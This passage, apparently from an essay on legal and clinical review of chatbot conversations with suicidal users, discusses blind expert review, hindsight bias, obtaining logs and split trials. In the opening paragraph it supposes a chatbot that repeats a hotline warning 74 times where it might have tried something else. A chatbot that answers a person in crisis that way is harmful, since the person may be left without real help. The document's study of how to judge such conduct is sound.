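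Cutting the log at decision points can make reviewers miss harm caused by repetition. Belli and colleagues point out that a reply can be safe by itself but harmful when a chatbot repeats it many times. Six clinicians might approve each of 74 hotline warnings separately and still think the chatbot should have tried something else by the tenth. The coordinator should therefore also ask for a verdict on the whole conversation just before revealing the ending.

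### Obtaining logs and using a review in court

The private logs of users who lived are the hardest material to obtain. A court could order the company to produce a random sample, as in the copyright cases, and have a neutral expert remove identifying details before the reviewers see it.

Invented logs would protect privacy, but reviewers might recognise them as invented. Clinicians in the VERA-MH test rated the realism of the simulated users' communication 2.9 out of 5 on average. If reviewers can tell which logs are invented, they will know which one is real and will probably guess why it is there.

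A smaller review needs only the family's permission. A journalist with a log could give three clinicians the conversation up to the disputed reply, without saying what happened to the user, and ask what a good reply would have been. Without matched logs, the clinicians would probably suspect a death, but they would at least give their own answers before reading the chatbot's.

In court, each side normally chooses and pays its own experts. In 2012, Christopher Robertson and David Yokum tested an alternative in which an intermediary recruits an expert who does not know which side is paying. They showed 275 mock jurors a staged medical malpractice trial. Jurors found a blinded expert more credible, and using one roughly doubled a side's odds of winning, which gives lawyers a selfish reason to use them. However, a lawyer could bring selection bias back by consulting several blinded experts and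 presenting only the favourable opinion, so judges should require each side to disclose how many it consulted.

Robertson and Yokum's expert did not know who was paying but could still know what had happened to the patient. An expert reviewing a chat transcript should not know who is paying or what happened to the user. California judges can appoint their own experts under section 730 of the Evidence Code, and could ask one to do a blind review for both sides.

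Judges can also split a trial, so that jurors decide one issue before they hear evidence on the next. In 1989, David Wexler and Robert Schopp proposed split trials to reduce hindsight bias in lawsuits over mental health care. Jurors would decide whether the care was adequate before learning the outcome. Irwin Horowitz and Kenneth Bordens tested split trials in 1990 with mock juries and a case about toxic pollution. Plaintiffs won less often when jurors decided the issues separately, but received more money when they did win. The experiment can't show which arrangement was fairer, because separating the issues may remove relevant evidence along with the bias.

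Most split trials do not hide the injury from the jury, and hiding the death would be very hard in a lawsuit over a suicide. Jurors who heard only that a company was on trial over a conversation about suicide would probably guess that the user had died. A judge could more realistically let jurors hear about the death and about how many of the blind reviewers had condemned each reply before learning of the death.
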